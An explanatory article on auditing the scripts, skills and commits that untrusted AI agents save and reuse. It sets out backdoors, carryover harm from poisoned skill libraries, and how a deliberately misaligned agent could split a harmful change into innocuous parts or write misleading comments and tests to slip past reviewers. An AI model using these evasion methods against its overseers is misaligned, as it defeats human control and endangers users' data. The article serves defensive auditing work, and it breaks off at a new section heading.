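# Auditing the tools, code libraries and other artifacts that an untrusted AI agent builds and reuses

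## What agents keep between tasks

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with software that lets it act. It gets an instruction, takes a step such as running a program or editing a file, receives the result, and continues until the task ends. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists creating files first among its examples of how an agent acts on its surroundings. Most of these files are useless an hour later, but some remain and the agent reuses them in later work, such as a script, a page of instructions, a changed setting, or an edit to a company's codebase. A persistent artifact is anything an agent writes in one task that can affect a later one.

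Auditing these artifacts means checking them for faults and hidden functions, and working out what they let the agent do that it could not do before. Much of this is ordinary code review, but it may be unknown whether the agent that wrote the code means well.

### The parts of an agent

The model consists of weights, billions of numbers set during training and unchanged by ordinary use. The software around it is the scaffold, or harness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "scaffolding" for the tools an agent gets and the code that connects them to the model. *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, lists the scaffold's parts: a system prompt (standing text at the start of every call to the model), code that routes the model's requests to the right tool, code that extracts the answer from the model's output, and supporting infrastructure. *SIA* defines the scaffold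 as fixed code rather than model output, but a persistent artifact starts as model output and then functions as part of the scaffold.

A tool is a single operation that the agent can call, such as a web search. A skill is a saved procedure, in prose, code or both, that the agent can load for a later task. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill as specifying when to use tools, in what order, and how to tell that the job is complete. It represents a skill as a triple, S = (M, R, C), where M is the main instruction document, R is the set of files that come with it (reference texts, templates, scripts), and C is the conditions under which the agent should fetch the skill. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the same field, distinguishes skills, which record how to act, from plans, which serve one session, and memories, which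 record what happened.

Whether a skill is text or code matters to an auditor. Given the same input and environment, a script normally does the same thing whichever model calls it, but text has an effect only through the model that reads it. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that a skill that helps one model can hurt another, so a verdict on a text skill may hold only for the model used to test it.

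The library is the collection of tools and skills that an agent keeps from task to task. An agent that works as a programmer also leaves commits, which are recorded changes to a codebase. Auditing a codebase with many such commits involves the same questions as auditing a library.

An untrusted agent is one whose good intentions nobody has established. It may be well behaved, but its overseers check its work as if it might not be. A control protocol is a set of rules for using such an agent, meant to prevent serious harm even if the agent intends it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) takes the idea from computer security and treats the AI system as an "untrusted insider", like an employee whose access the firm limits and whose actions it monitors.

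### One helper, from Monday to Friday

Suppose that on Monday an office agent is asked to convert a supplier's public price list from an outdated spreadsheet format into a plain table. It writes a forty-line script, fixes an error that appears when it runs the script, and gets a clean table. To make checking easier, the script also saves a copy of every table it converts in a folder that the whole office can open, which is harmless in this case because the price list is public.

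The agent then decides whether to keep the script. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes one way to make this decision, used by an agent of the same name that plays the video game Minecraft and is built on the language model GPT-4. The agent writes a program, runs it in the game, and uses errors and game messages to revise it. A second instance of GPT-4 judges whether the program achieved the task. If it did, the program enters the library. If the agent is still stuck after four rounds, it moves on to another task. A check that tests only whether the task succeeded would pass the office script, even with the shared folder.

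The agent then stores the program with a label. In Voyager, a smaller model writes a description of each program, and the system turns the description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the lists for texts with similar meaning. The system stores the program as a value with the embedding as its key, so later searches run on the description. The office agent might label its script "converts old spreadsheets to plain tables", which is accurate but doesn't mention the copy.

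On Friday a colleague asks for the payroll in the same plain format. The agent is in a new session and has no record of Monday's conversation, but it still has the library. Voyager would fetch the five programs whose descriptions most closely match its plan. *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a format that loads skills in stages. Each skill is a folder containing a file named SKILL.md. At the start of a session the agent sees only the name and description of each installed skill. It opens the full file if the skill looks relevant, and opens other files in the folder only when it needs them.

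The agent then runs the script, which copies the payroll to the shared folder. The agent may not have read the code. Anthropic gives the example of a bundled Python script that extracts the fields of a PDF form. The agent can run it without loading either the script or the PDF into its context (the text the model has before it). This saves time and money, but it also means the agent can run code without judging at that point what the code will do.

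The last step is revision. For example, a user complains about garbled dates, the agent edits the script, and the following week it edits the script again. *SkillClaw* (2026) assigns revision to a separate agent, which is prompted to read the records of past sessions and write new or updated skill files. Its workspace stores a snapshot of each earlier version and a file of evidence for the change. This kind of record, which shows who or what made an artifact, from which inputs and by which steps, is called the artifact's provenance. With the old versions, a reviewer can compare each edit with the previous version (incremental review), or check either the whole current state or all changes since the last trusted version (cumulative review). If nobody reviewed Monday's version, an incremental review of the date fix will miss the lines about the shared folder, because the fix didn't change them.

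Revision can also remove content unintentionally. Guo and colleagues had six models rewrite expert skills thirty times in a row, with no task or test result to guide them. They split each original into items such as list entries and code blocks, and had the same models write ten skills on each topic without seeing the expert's text. After thirty rounds, 84.2 per cent of the items that appeared in all ten of these skills survived, compared with 23.1 per cent of those that appeared in none. Thirty rewrites without feedback is a harsh test, but the gap was already present after the first. A line such as "do not use this on personnel files" is local knowledge that a model would not supply by itself, so a rewrite could plausibly drop it.

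### Two update rules

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, describe this process formally. An agent has four parts that can change:

θ = (model, memory, tools, workflow)

The workflow is the order in which the system goes about its steps, or in which several agents divide them. The agent carries out a task and leaves a trajectory τ, the full sequence of states and actions. It then receives feedback r, from its environment or from its own assessment. An evolution function f produces the next agent:

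θ′ = f(θ, τ, r)

One or more of the four parts may differ afterwards. On Monday only the tools changed. The designer wants an f that maximizes the sum of u(τ, r) over many tasks, where the utility u typically measures performance. A copy of the payroll in the wrong folder does not lower that sum unless the designer has defined u to penalize it.

*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same rule, except that parts of f can belong to θ. An agent that is allowed to edit its own scaffold may also edit the code that controls what gets saved, in which case an audit has to cover that code as well as the saved files.

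Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, hold everything still except the library. Their rule is

L(t+1) = E(L(t), Q(t), T(t))

where L(t) is the present library, Q(t) a block of tasks, T(t) the trajectories from those tasks, and E the method that writes and edits skills. Conversations, stray files and running programs disappear after each task. Whatever changes in the agent's later behaviour must then have come through the library, which makes this the more useful rule for an auditor, though it leaves out agents that retrain their own weights.

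Each library also depends on the one before it, because L(t) is an input to the rule that produces L(t+1). Expanding the rule by one step gives L(t+1) = E(E(L(t−1), Q(t−1), T(t−1)), Q(t), T(t)), and the expansion can continue back to the first library. A flaw from the first block of tasks can therefore reach the tenth version without appearing in any of the nine later updates, and an update that looks harmless may rely on something already in the library.

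Mao and colleagues reason that a saved skill can do damage later only if three things happen: the agent writes an unsafe procedure into the skill, a later task retrieves it, and the agent causes harm by following it. They call these the authoring, retrieval and execution gates. In their example, a user asks a coding agent for a Git hook (a script that runs automatically at certain points in version control) that sends local environment files, which often hold passwords, to a team address. The user also asks the agent to save the hook as the standard convention. Many tasks later, a user in a new session asks only for the standard hooks for a fresh copy of the code. The agent follows the saved skill and writes a hook that sends the private file to the outside address. Without the skill, the agent handles the same request safely. This is an example of carryover harm, which occurs in a harmless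 task because of something saved in an earlier one. Both research groups produced it in experiments.

### How agents came to keep tools

Voyager is the usual starting point. Wang and colleagues could prompt GPT-4 but not change its weights, so the agent's progress had to accumulate outside the model, largely in a library of programs. They also gave the finished library to AutoGPT, an agent that hadn't helped write it, and AutoGPT performed better with the library than without it.

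By 2025, agents outside games were packaging their own tools. Alita, the framework on which Shao and colleagues modeled their tool experiments, wraps each tool it creates as a service under the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to outside software. Alita can then call the tool in later tasks like any other.

Skill files reached production software on 16 October 2025, when Anthropic announced the SKILL.md format for its products, including the coding agent Claude Code. It published the format as an open standard in December. People were meant to write most of these skills, perhaps with the agent's help, but Anthropic hoped that agents would eventually create, edit and evaluate skills on their own. Guo and colleagues report that public repositories held millions of skill files within a year of the format's introduction.

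In 2026 agents took over much of the editing. Mao and colleagues could choose among several published methods that update a library from records of past work, and one of the agents they tested, Hermes, has a built-in background review that writes skills as it runs. The quality of the revisions is now a research problem. According to *Skill-V* (2026), existing self-evolving libraries mainly add new strategies, and the paper proposes a library that also tests and corrects old ones. As Guo and colleagues point out, there is often no labelled task or reliable judge to test against when a skill needs adapting, so models also rewrite skills without testing them.

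### Where the harm in a saved file comes from

Shah and colleagues sort the risks of AI partly by which actor, if any, has bad intent. The same question applies to saved files, though the answers differ slightly.

The copy in the shared folder is the agent's mistake, and nobody intended the payroll to leak. Shao and colleagues describe the same pattern, in which an agent reuses a tool from one domain in another, where the tool exposes private data.

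Suppose the agent had copied the conversion routine from a public repository instead of writing it, and the routine's author had added a line that sends each file to an outside server. The harm would then come from an outsider's influence. Such a line is a backdoor, a hidden function that gives someone who knows about it access or effects that others do not expect. In Shah and colleagues' category of misuse, the user instructs the system to do harm. With a library, a stranger who publishes code, the author of a web page the agent read, or an earlier user can also leave something behind that affects a later user who asked for nothing wrong.

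The agent may also put the line in on purpose. This falls under what Shah and colleagues call misalignment, where the AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. Control protocols exist to cover this possibility.

The harmful line may be identical in all these cases, so reading it will not always reveal its origin. The origin still matters because it determines what else an auditor can rely on. Shah and colleagues expect standard safety engineering, such as testing, to work about as well against an agent's mistakes as against human error, since no adversary is trying to pass the tests. If an outsider is to blame, a reviewer can use provenance to narrow the search, starting with whatever the agent took from elsewhere. If the agent itself intends harm, its comments, its description of the script and the tests it wrote may all be meant to mislead. Real cases will mix these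 causes. The Git hook began with a user's harmful request, and the agent carried it forward because it failed to see that the convention was unsafe.

### Why an audit of the weights misses it

Auditing the weights means examining the model by questioning it, trying it on harmful requests, or studying its internal workings. For the office agent, every such examination would give the same result on Friday as on Monday, because no weight has changed. Mao and colleagues designed their test to include a check beforehand that an agent with an empty library behaved safely on each of their harmless tasks. An auditor who tried those tasks on the agent without its library would therefore have passed it.

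Saved artifacts matter for auditing an agent's intent as well as for catching mistakes and outside interference, even though any intentions are presumably in the model's weights. If auditors find something wrong with a model and the company replaces it, the old model's scripts are still in the library, and the new model calls them, possibly without reading them. AutoGPT's gains from Voyager's library show that saved code can work for an agent that did not write it, and nothing suggests that only useful code transfers. A clean audit of the current model therefore covers what it is likely to write next, but not what earlier models left in the library.

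A model's test results are an uncertain guide to how an agent built on it will behave, even if the agent keeps no library. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that inferring an agent's behaviour from the bare model's answers rests on an unsubstantiated assumption, because the two differ in their inputs, outputs, interactions and internal processing, though the paper describes its own evidence as preliminary. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) cites a study of 750 tasks in which the agent's architecture affected safety more than the choice of model did. The inference is even harder when an agent keeps adding to its own scaffold.

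Lin and colleagues argue that defenders can treat an ordinary agent's weights and tool set as fixed, but that nothing in a self-evolving agent is fixed, and a dangerous tool that proves useful will stay in its library permanently. This seems too strong for files. They also observe that changes to text are reversible, while nobody can precisely roll back a change to the weights. People can copy a folder of scripts, compare it with last month's copy, delete what they don't want and read every line of the rest.

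## What a review of code can establish in principle

A reviewer who reads every line of a library may still not know what its tools do in combination. Suppose the office agent wrote three helpers in different weeks. The first reads the settings file and prints its contents, including the database password, on the screen. The second runs every tool in the library once an hour to check that it still works, and saves whatever each tool prints in a log folder. The third uploads the log folder every night to an outside firm that diagnoses faults. A reviewer could reasonably accept each helper on its own. With all three in place, the password goes to the outside firm every night, although no helper contains an instruction to send it.

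The password leaks only when all three helpers are in the library. Without the settings reader, the logs hold nothing secret. Without the scheduler, the password appears only on the screen of whoever asked for it. Without the uploader, the logs stay in the office. A reviewer who reads only the newest helper therefore won't find the leak, whichever helper was added last.

### Safe parts and an unsafe whole

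Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, models this formally using capabilities, such as reading a file, and rules of the form "a system with u1 and u2 also has v". The closure of a set of capabilities A, written cl(A), contains A and everything the system can gain by applying the rules repeatedly until they add nothing new. Some capabilities are forbidden, and A is safe if cl(A) contains none of them.

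The proof that two safe sets can combine into an unsafe one needs three capabilities and one rule:

{u1, u2} → f, where f is forbidden

The sets {u1} and {u2} are each safe because the rule needs both u1 and u2, but {u1, u2} reaches the forbidden capability f. For the three helpers, the rule has three conditions and f is the password leaving the office. *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026) derives the same result in Datalog, a simple logic language of facts and rules, and traces it to the "and" in the rule. If every rule had a single condition, the problem could not arise, because one of the two sets would have reached f on its own.

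Spera does not claim that the mathematics is new, and notes that security researchers have spent decades studying attacks that combine permissions. The paper applies the idea to agents' tools. Of 900 recorded task runs from two public benchmarks, 42.6 per cent included a step that needed several capabilities at once. Such steps are evidently common in ordinary tool use, but the figure doesn't measure how often they lead to harm.

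To test a new rule, Spera computes the closure of the current system with the rule added. The computation grows roughly in proportion to the size of the rule set, so a computer can repeat it at every change. The input is the hard part, because somebody has to describe what each tool can do, and whoever hides a function in a tool will leave it out of the description. The test therefore finds bad combinations of known functions, but an auditor needs other means to find unknown functions.

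The three-capability example in Spera's preprint contradicts another of its claims, a theorem of diminishing returns under which a new capability adds less the more a system already has. In the example, u1 adds only itself to an empty system, but adds both itself and f to a system that already has u2. A reviewer therefore can't assume that a tool that adds little today would add even less to a larger library.

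### Following the information

An auditor can also trace the password itself, which avoids having to list the dangerous combinations in advance. Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, gives every place that can hold information a security class. The simplest scheme has two classes, H for confidential and L for everything else. A flow relation, written →, sets out which class may pass information to which. L may flow to H, but H may not flow to L. If a program computes a value from inputs a1 to an and stores it in b, the check is

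class(a1) ⊕ … ⊕ class(an) → class(b)

where ⊕ gives the lowest class that all the inputs may flow into. A total that depends on one confidential number and ninety-nine public ones is confidential.

In the office library, the settings file is labeled H and the outside firm L, and the auditor must also label the log folder. If the auditor labels it L, the check fails at the scheduler, which writes the reader's confidential output into the folder. If the auditor labels it H, the scheduler passes but the uploader fails. Neither label lets both helpers pass, so the analysis exposes the leak. The separate reviews missed the leak because one reviewer assumed the log folder was private, while another assumed it held nothing secret.

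Denning also shows that a sequence of operations is secure if each operation is secure. This does not contradict Spera's theorem, because Denning checks every operation against one set of labels for the whole system. The flow relation must also be transitive, meaning that if information may flow from A to B and from B to C, it may flow from A to C. Reviews of separate parts can therefore give assurance about the whole, as long as all the reviewers use the same labels for everything the parts share. Denning and Denning (1977), in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, build the check into a compiler. They also require the linker, which joins separately compiled parts, to confirm that the labels one part declares for outside files and procedures match the real ones. A similar check could run whenever a new tool is added to an agent's library.

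The analysis has to cover more than copying. Denning and Denning give this example, in which x is either 0 or 1:

y := 1; if x = 0 then y := 0

A program can make y equal x without copying x into y, by setting y in a conditional statement that tests x. This is called an implicit flow. A compiler can catch it by checking that information in the condition's security class may flow into everything the conditional statement can change. A reviewer who only searches for lines that copy a password would miss a script that leaks it this way, one bit at a time.

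A skill written in prose has no program statements to label, and neither does the model that reads it. An auditor could instead use a coarser method that Denning describes, which works without looking inside a process. Each process has a clearance. It may read only from classes that may flow into that clearance, and write only to classes that the clearance may flow into. For the office agent, a session with clearance to read the payroll could then send nothing outside the office, which would prevent the leak but also block harmless emails such as a lunch order.

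Both methods leave out covert channels, such as a program that signals a secret by slowing the machine down. Composition is also less dependable when tools run at the same time and respond to each other. Non-interference, a strict form of the requirement, means roughly that nothing a person without clearance can observe depends on secret inputs. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved that combining systems preserves non-interference if there is no feedback between them. Non-interference can fail when there is feedback, though they also give a method of combining systems that preserves it. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld, in *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems*, show that a version of non-interference that several practical tools enforce can fail when two secure systems run in parallel. An auditor therefore can't rely on certifying each tool alone if the library's tools run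 side by side.

### Small allowances

Incremental review can fail even when the changes don't interact. Let d(v, w) be the distance from version v to version w in something that matters, such as the number of people who can open the payroll. An incremental reviewer accepts version i if d(v(i−1), v(i)) ≤ ε, where ε is a small allowance. After n accepted changes, the reviewer can conclude only that

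d(v(0), v(n)) ≤ nε

and if every change goes in the same direction, the total can reach nε. A reviewer who sees nothing odd in giving two more people access will have let in a hundred after fifty changes. A cumulative reviewer compares v(n) with the last trusted version, v(0), and accepts it only if the total distance is within a budget B. That limit stays the same however many steps the agent takes.

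Legitimate changes also use up the budget, so someone eventually has to approve a new trusted version. If they do this after every change without rereading all the code, they are doing incremental review again. The choice of d also matters. Changed lines are easy to count, but the count can understate a dangerous change. The last of the three helpers might be only ten lines long, yet adding it releases the password.

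The risk that review misses a harmful change grows with the number of changes. If each of n changes has a probability ε of being harmful by itself and passing review, the chance that at least one such change gets through is at most nε. If the errors are independent, the chance is 1 − (1 − ε)^n. With ε at 1 per cent and a hundred changes, that is about 63 per cent.

### The break-even rate for a change in parts

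An author who splits a harmful change into parts makes each part look more innocent, but also gives reviewers more chances to notice something. Suppose a reviewer catches the whole change with probability p. The author splits it into k parts, and the reviewer catches each part with probability q, independently of the others. All the parts get through with probability (1 − q)^k. The reviewer does as well as before if

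1 − (1 − q)^k = p, which gives q = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/k)

For p = 0.9 and k = 10, (1 − p)^(1/k) is 0.1^0.1, or about 0.79, so q is about 0.21. A reviewer who would catch the whole change 90% of the time needs to catch each tenth of it only about 21% of the time to break even. The table gives the break-even rate for other cases.

| Chance of catching the whole change | 2 parts | 5 parts | 10 parts | 50 parts |
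|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 29% | 13% | 7% | 1.4% |
| 90% | 68% | 37% | 21% | 4.5% |
| 99% | 90% | 60% | 37% | 8.8% |

These targets are easy to meet if each part still carries some sign of the harm. If the parts are like the three helpers, a reviewer has no more reason to stop them than any other change. Suppose the reviewer mistakenly stops 2 per cent of ordinary changes and stops these parts at the same rate. The chance of stopping at least one of ten parts is then 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for the whole change. Experiments that measure detection rates are needed to determine which case is closer to practice.

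The assumption most likely to fail is that the reviewer's chance of catching each part is independent of the others. Often the same person or model reviews every part, and a blind spot that hides one part will hide the next. Suppose the reviewer has a 42 per cent chance of catching each part of one kind of harmful scheme and never catches any part of another kind, and that the two kinds are equally common. The average rate per part is 21 per cent. If each scheme has ten parts, the reviewer catches at least one part in nearly all schemes of the first kind and in none of the second, so the overall rate is about 50 per cent, rather than the 90 per cent that independence would give.

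Unequal parts are less of a problem. If some parts are easier to detect than others but the average detection rate is the same, a reviewer is more likely to catch at least one, because a single conspicuous part can reveal the scheme. But the author chooses how to divide the scheme and will try to leave no part conspicuous.

The calculation also assumes that catching one part defeats the whole scheme. If the reviewer only rejects that part, the agent can rewrite it and submit it again while the other nine stay in the library. Ten reviews also produce more false alarms than one. If each review has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, a harmless change split into ten parts sets off at least one about 40 per cent of the time, so reviewers may be tempted to relax their standards for small changes.

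### What no checker can decide

Automatic methods are limited in what they can establish about a program, even when they can examine all of it. In *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, Rice (1953) considered sets of numbers that some program can list. Rice proved that if some of these sets have a property and others lack it, no general method can decide, from the program that lists a set, whether the set has that property. In the broader form that programmers usually use, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do.

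No algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will ever send out the password. Suppose a checker could. For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P in a sealed simulation and sends out the password only if P finishes. The checker's verdict on the new program would then reveal whether P ever finishes. No algorithm can decide that for every P, a result known as the undecidability of the halting problem, so the checker cannot exist.

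Requiring every tool to finish does not remove the difficulty. Rice shows that it remains for functions that return an answer for every input, and even for primitive recursive functions, which are roughly those a program can compute using loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start. Such a tool still accepts infinitely many inputs, any of which might trigger a backdoor.

The theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program, but an auditor can manage with one that sometimes refuses a safe program. Denning and Denning make this trade explicitly. They show that nobody can decide in general whether some execution of a program will cause a forbidden flow. Their compiler tests a stricter condition, that no statement in the program specifies such a flow, whether or not the statement ever runs. It therefore rejects

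if x = 0 then if x ≠ 0 then y := z

when z may not flow to y, even though the assignment can never happen. Every program that passes is secure under the policy, at the price of turning away some secure programs. This seems a good bargain for an agent's library, since the agent can rewrite a rejected tool in a plainer form.

An auditor can also require tools to be written in a language that has no way to open a network connection, so that nobody has to check each tool for that. The theorem also does not rule out checks of bounded behaviour. If the input size and the number of steps are limited, there are finitely many cases, and a computer could in principle try them all. In practice, a trigger only twenty bytes long has 2^160 possible values, about 10^48, so random testing has almost no chance of hitting it. Methods that reason about many inputs together can sometimes cover such a space.

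Rice's theorem applies only to methods that work for all programs. Rice notes that special methods will exist for particular functions. A forty-line script that converts a table may well be simple enough for a person to establish everything it does.

### Clean source and a dirty compiler

All of these checks examine source code, but the machine runs the compiler's output. Thompson's 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* explains how that output can differ from what the source code specifies.

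A program can print an exact copy of its own source, along with any amount of extra material. A compiler can also retain information that is no longer in its source. Compilers are often written in the language they compile, so each version compiles the next. Thompson's example is a code for the vertical tab character, \v. The programmer first has to write in the compiler's source that \v is character number 11. After one round of compilation, the programmer can replace the number in the source with \v itself, because the compiled compiler already translates \v to 11. From then on, the number passes from one compiled version to the next without appearing in the source.

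The last stage uses this to hide a backdoor. Thompson altered the compiler so that it recognized the Unix login program and compiled it to accept a second password of his choosing. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this change, so he described a second alteration, which makes the compiler recognize its own source and put both alterations back in. Once the programmer has compiled and installed this version, the programmer can restore the original source. Every later compiler and every login program it compiles will still contain the backdoor, but the source of neither will show it.

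Thompson concluded that no amount of "source-level verification or scrutiny" protects against untrusted code. He said he could have used an assembler, a loader or processor microcode for his attack instead of a compiler. He credited the idea to an Air Force critique of the Multics operating system that he could no longer identify. It was Karger and Schell's 1974 security evaluation, which *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010) cites.

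How much a review of an agent's library can establish depends on which programs come between the text a reviewer reads and the instructions the machine carries out. These may include a compiler or interpreter, a package installer, and the part of the scaffold that loads skills. If the agent has never been able to write to any of them, Thompson's argument is no special reason to suspect the agent, though an outsider could still have tampered with them. If the agent maintains its own build scripts or loader, finding nothing wrong in the code of its tools proves much less.

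Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, offers a reply. The method uses a second compiler, T, to test a suspect compiler, A, against A's own source. In the simplest case, where A's executable is supposed to be the result of A compiling itself, the test runs as follows:

1. Use T to compile the source of A. Call the result X.
2. Use X to compile the source of A again. Call the result Y.
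3. Compare Y with the existing executable of A, bit by bit.

A second compiler, T, can help check compiler A for Thompson's backdoor. T compiles A's source into an executable, X, which then compiles the same source into Y. X will normally differ from A's executable because the two compilers choose different machine instructions. But if T compiles faithfully, X behaves as A's source specifies. If A's executable does too, it and X should produce identical output from identical source, so Y should match A's executable exactly. If A carries the backdoor and T does not, A's executable contains extra code that is missing from Y.

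The conclusion depends on several conditions. T can be slow or untrustworthy in other respects, but it must not carry a backdoor that corrupts this compilation in the same way. T must be able to compile A's source, and the source must not rely on details that the two compilers treat differently. Compilation must be deterministic, since even a time stamp in the output could prevent a match. Reproducible builds, in which separate parties compile the same source and expect identical files, also need deterministic compilation. The tester must also trust the machine and the program that makes the comparison.

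A match establishes that the executable corresponds to its source, but somebody still has to review the source, which could itself be harmful. A mismatch may come from a backdoor or from an overlooked build setting. For an audit of an untrusted agent, the compiler T should also be one that the agent had no part in writing or installing.

### Code that comes with a proof

An auditor can also leave the harder task, proving that the code obeys a safety policy, to the code's author and only check the proof. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) describes proof-carrying code, which lets an operating system's kernel (its core) accept a program from an untrusted source. The kernel publishes a safety policy, and the author supplies the program in machine code with a formal proof that it obeys the policy. The kernel runs the program only after checking that the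 proof is valid. The kernel needs no signature or outside authority to vouch for the author.

In the usual design, the receiving side uses the code and the policy to work out a logical statement that, if true, guarantees the code obeys the policy. The proof must prove that statement. If someone tampers with the code afterwards, the statement changes, and the old proof fails unless it also proves the new statement. Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one is mechanical, because each step must follow from earlier steps by a fixed rule. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out this approach, because the checker doesn't have to decide whether every possible program obeys the policy. It can reject any program without a valid proof, including safe programs whose authors couldn't find one.

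This division of labour suits an untrusted agent because the validity of a proof does not depend on the agent's intentions. The auditor still has to trust the proof checker, the program that derives the statement from the code, the axioms of the logic, and the description of how the machine behaves. A mistake in any of these could let a bad program through with a valid proof. Later designs make the trusted part much smaller by proving more from basic logic. Proofs about source code also depend on the compiler, which is one reason to attach the proof to the machine code.

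A proof covers only the specification, the written statement of what the code must or must not do. Suppose the office agent proves that its conversion script produces a table with the same cells as the spreadsheet. Even if the proof is flawless, the script could still save a copy of the payroll in the shared folder, because the specification doesn't mention other files. To rule this out, the auditor would have to add a requirement that the script write only to one named file. If the agent also drafts the specification, the auditor has to read it as sceptically as the code, though the specification may be much shorter.

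Proving things about each tool separately also doesn't solve the original problem. The agent could prove that the settings reader prints the settings, that the scheduler saves what each tool prints, and that the uploader sends the log folder to the right firm. All three proofs would be valid, but the tools together would still send the password out of the office every night. To prevent that, the auditor needs a requirement on the whole library, such as that nothing derived from the settings file may reach an outside address. The auditor also needs a new proof that the library meets this requirement each time the agent adds a tool.

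## Experiments with agents that write and reuse their own tools

How much review a library needs depends partly on how often agents save something harmful in it. Shao and colleagues measured this for tools that agents wrote while handling ordinary requests. Mao and colleagues started with harmful requests, then tracked what the agent saved through later, harmless work. The two studies report widely different rates, largely because they count different things.

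### Vulnerable tools from ordinary requests

Shao and colleagues gave agents pairs of similar tasks. In one pair, the user first asks the agent to extract a tar file (many files bundled into one) to a given folder, and the agent may write and save a tool for this. The user then asks it to extract a second archive to the current folder. An archive stores a path for each file in it, and the second archive might contain a path such as ../etc/passwd, where the two dots mean "go up one folder". A tool that doesn't check these paths can write files outside the folder the user chose. The first task would not expose this fault because an ordinary archive contains no such path.

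The researchers wrote 25 pairs of tasks, each aimed at a different type of vulnerability, and ran them with eight models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the eight, judged the second task of each pair and sorted the unsafe outcomes by cause. In some cases the saved tool was vulnerable, and in others the agent used a sound tool unsafely, typically by leaving out a security check between steps.

On average, 65.5 per cent of the second tasks ended unsafely. Vulnerable tools accounted for 34.5 percentage points of this and unsafe use of sound tools for 31.0. An auditor who found every fault in the saved tools would therefore have prevented only about half of the failures. To prevent the rest, someone would have to check how the agent applies a tool to each new task.

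The rate ranged from 56 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76 per cent for GPT-4o. With 25 pairs per model, those rates represent 14 and 19 unsafe outcomes, a difference too small to rank the models reliably. Gemini 2.5 Pro may also have judged its own work leniently. Newer models have superseded all eight. The paper's introduction gives the figure as "over 76% of cases", which matches GPT-4o's rate, the highest in the results, rather than the average.

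The 65.5 per cent figure also doesn't measure how much harm comes from keeping tools, because a model that wrote a careless extraction tool might write equally careless code if it had to start again. But when an agent reuses a faulty tool from its library, the fault comes back without any new code for a reviewer to look at.

Some faults appear only when the task changes. In one of five further cases that the researchers wrote by hand, an agent made a tool to remove a fixed list of personal details, such as names and phone numbers, from customer data. The agent later used it on medical data, where the tool left in ages and postal codes, which can help to identify a patient. A reviewer could have been right to approve the tool for customer data.

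### Tools built from other people's code

Agents also make tools by packaging code they find online. To test whether agents notice hidden malicious code, Shao and colleagues inserted harmful snippets from an existing test set into eight popular GitHub projects, producing 371 tampered samples. They gave the agent a text digest of each tampered project and counted how often it refused to package the code.

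The agents rarely refused. Of the six models, Qwen3-235B refused most often, turning down 27 of 371 samples (7.28 per cent). GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B turned down one each.

The researchers then told the agent to assess each project's safety first and to refuse to package an unsafe one. Refusals rose to 69.0 per cent for Qwen3-235B, and from 2.70 to 68.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both models could evidently recognize much of the malicious code but rarely checked for it unless instructed to. The instruction is easy to add and seems worth including for any agent that packages outside code, but nearly a third of the tampered projects still got through. The refusal rate on tampered projects also doesn't show how many clean ones the agent would reject under the same instruction, so a model that refused almost every project would score well on this test.

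Shao and colleagues propose two checks for tools that agents write themselves. Static analysis, which examines code without running it, would scan each new tool before it enters the library. A model would then assess the tool again whenever the agent reuses it in a new context. The second check is aimed at failures like the one with the medical data, but the researchers did not test either check.

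### Following a skill into later work

In Mao and colleagues' experiment, each task runs in a new container (a sealed software environment), and only the skill library carries over between tasks. The researchers ran 25 episodes of 21 tasks each, 525 in all. Each episode has seven blocks of three tasks. The first, third and fifth blocks contain harmful requests, and the second, fourth and sixth contain related harmless work. An automatic method updates the library after each of these six blocks. The last block is a new session of harmless tasks with no library updates.

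Every episode has its own harmful goal, and the researchers designed the episodes around three ways in which an update can lose a distinction that matters:

- In eight episodes, the harmful requests attach a harmful procedure to an ordinary label such as "monitoring". A later user means only the ordinary thing, but the skill supplies the harmful procedure.
- In another eight, harmful and harmless tasks use the same kind of automation but differ in which data it may collect or what access it gives. The skill keeps the automation and drops the limit.
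- In the remaining nine, the harmful requests involve a whole chain, such as collecting, processing and sending data. A later task needs only part of the chain, but the agent carries out all of it.

The last kind resembles the office helpers that together leaked a password, but it should be easier for a reviewer to spot because a single file can contain every step.

The researchers measured the three gates (authoring, retrieval and execution) separately. One model rated the content of each saved skill from 1 (safe) to 5 (an explicit unsafe policy), and a skill with a rating of 3 or more counted as unsafe. The software recorded which skills the agent loaded. Another model judged whether the agent had completed a harmful goal. Formally, an episode shows the full failure if

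Auth(L7) and, for some task q in the new session, Ret(q, L7) and Harm(q, L7) > Harm(q, L0)

L7 is the final library and L0 is the original one. Auth means that the library contains an unsafe skill, Ret means that the agent loads such a skill for task q, and Harm means that the agent completes a harmful goal on q.

Model judges make mistakes, so three people labelled 450 of the task records and about 100 skills without seeing the models' verdicts. The main judge of harm agreed with the human majority on 93.3 per cent of the records, and a second judge, from a different developer, on 93.6 per cent. Pairs of human annotators agreed 93.8 per cent of the time. The judges were therefore about as consistent as people on this material, but an error rate of 6 or 7 per cent matters when the measured rate of harm is only a few per cent.

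### How often the harm carried over

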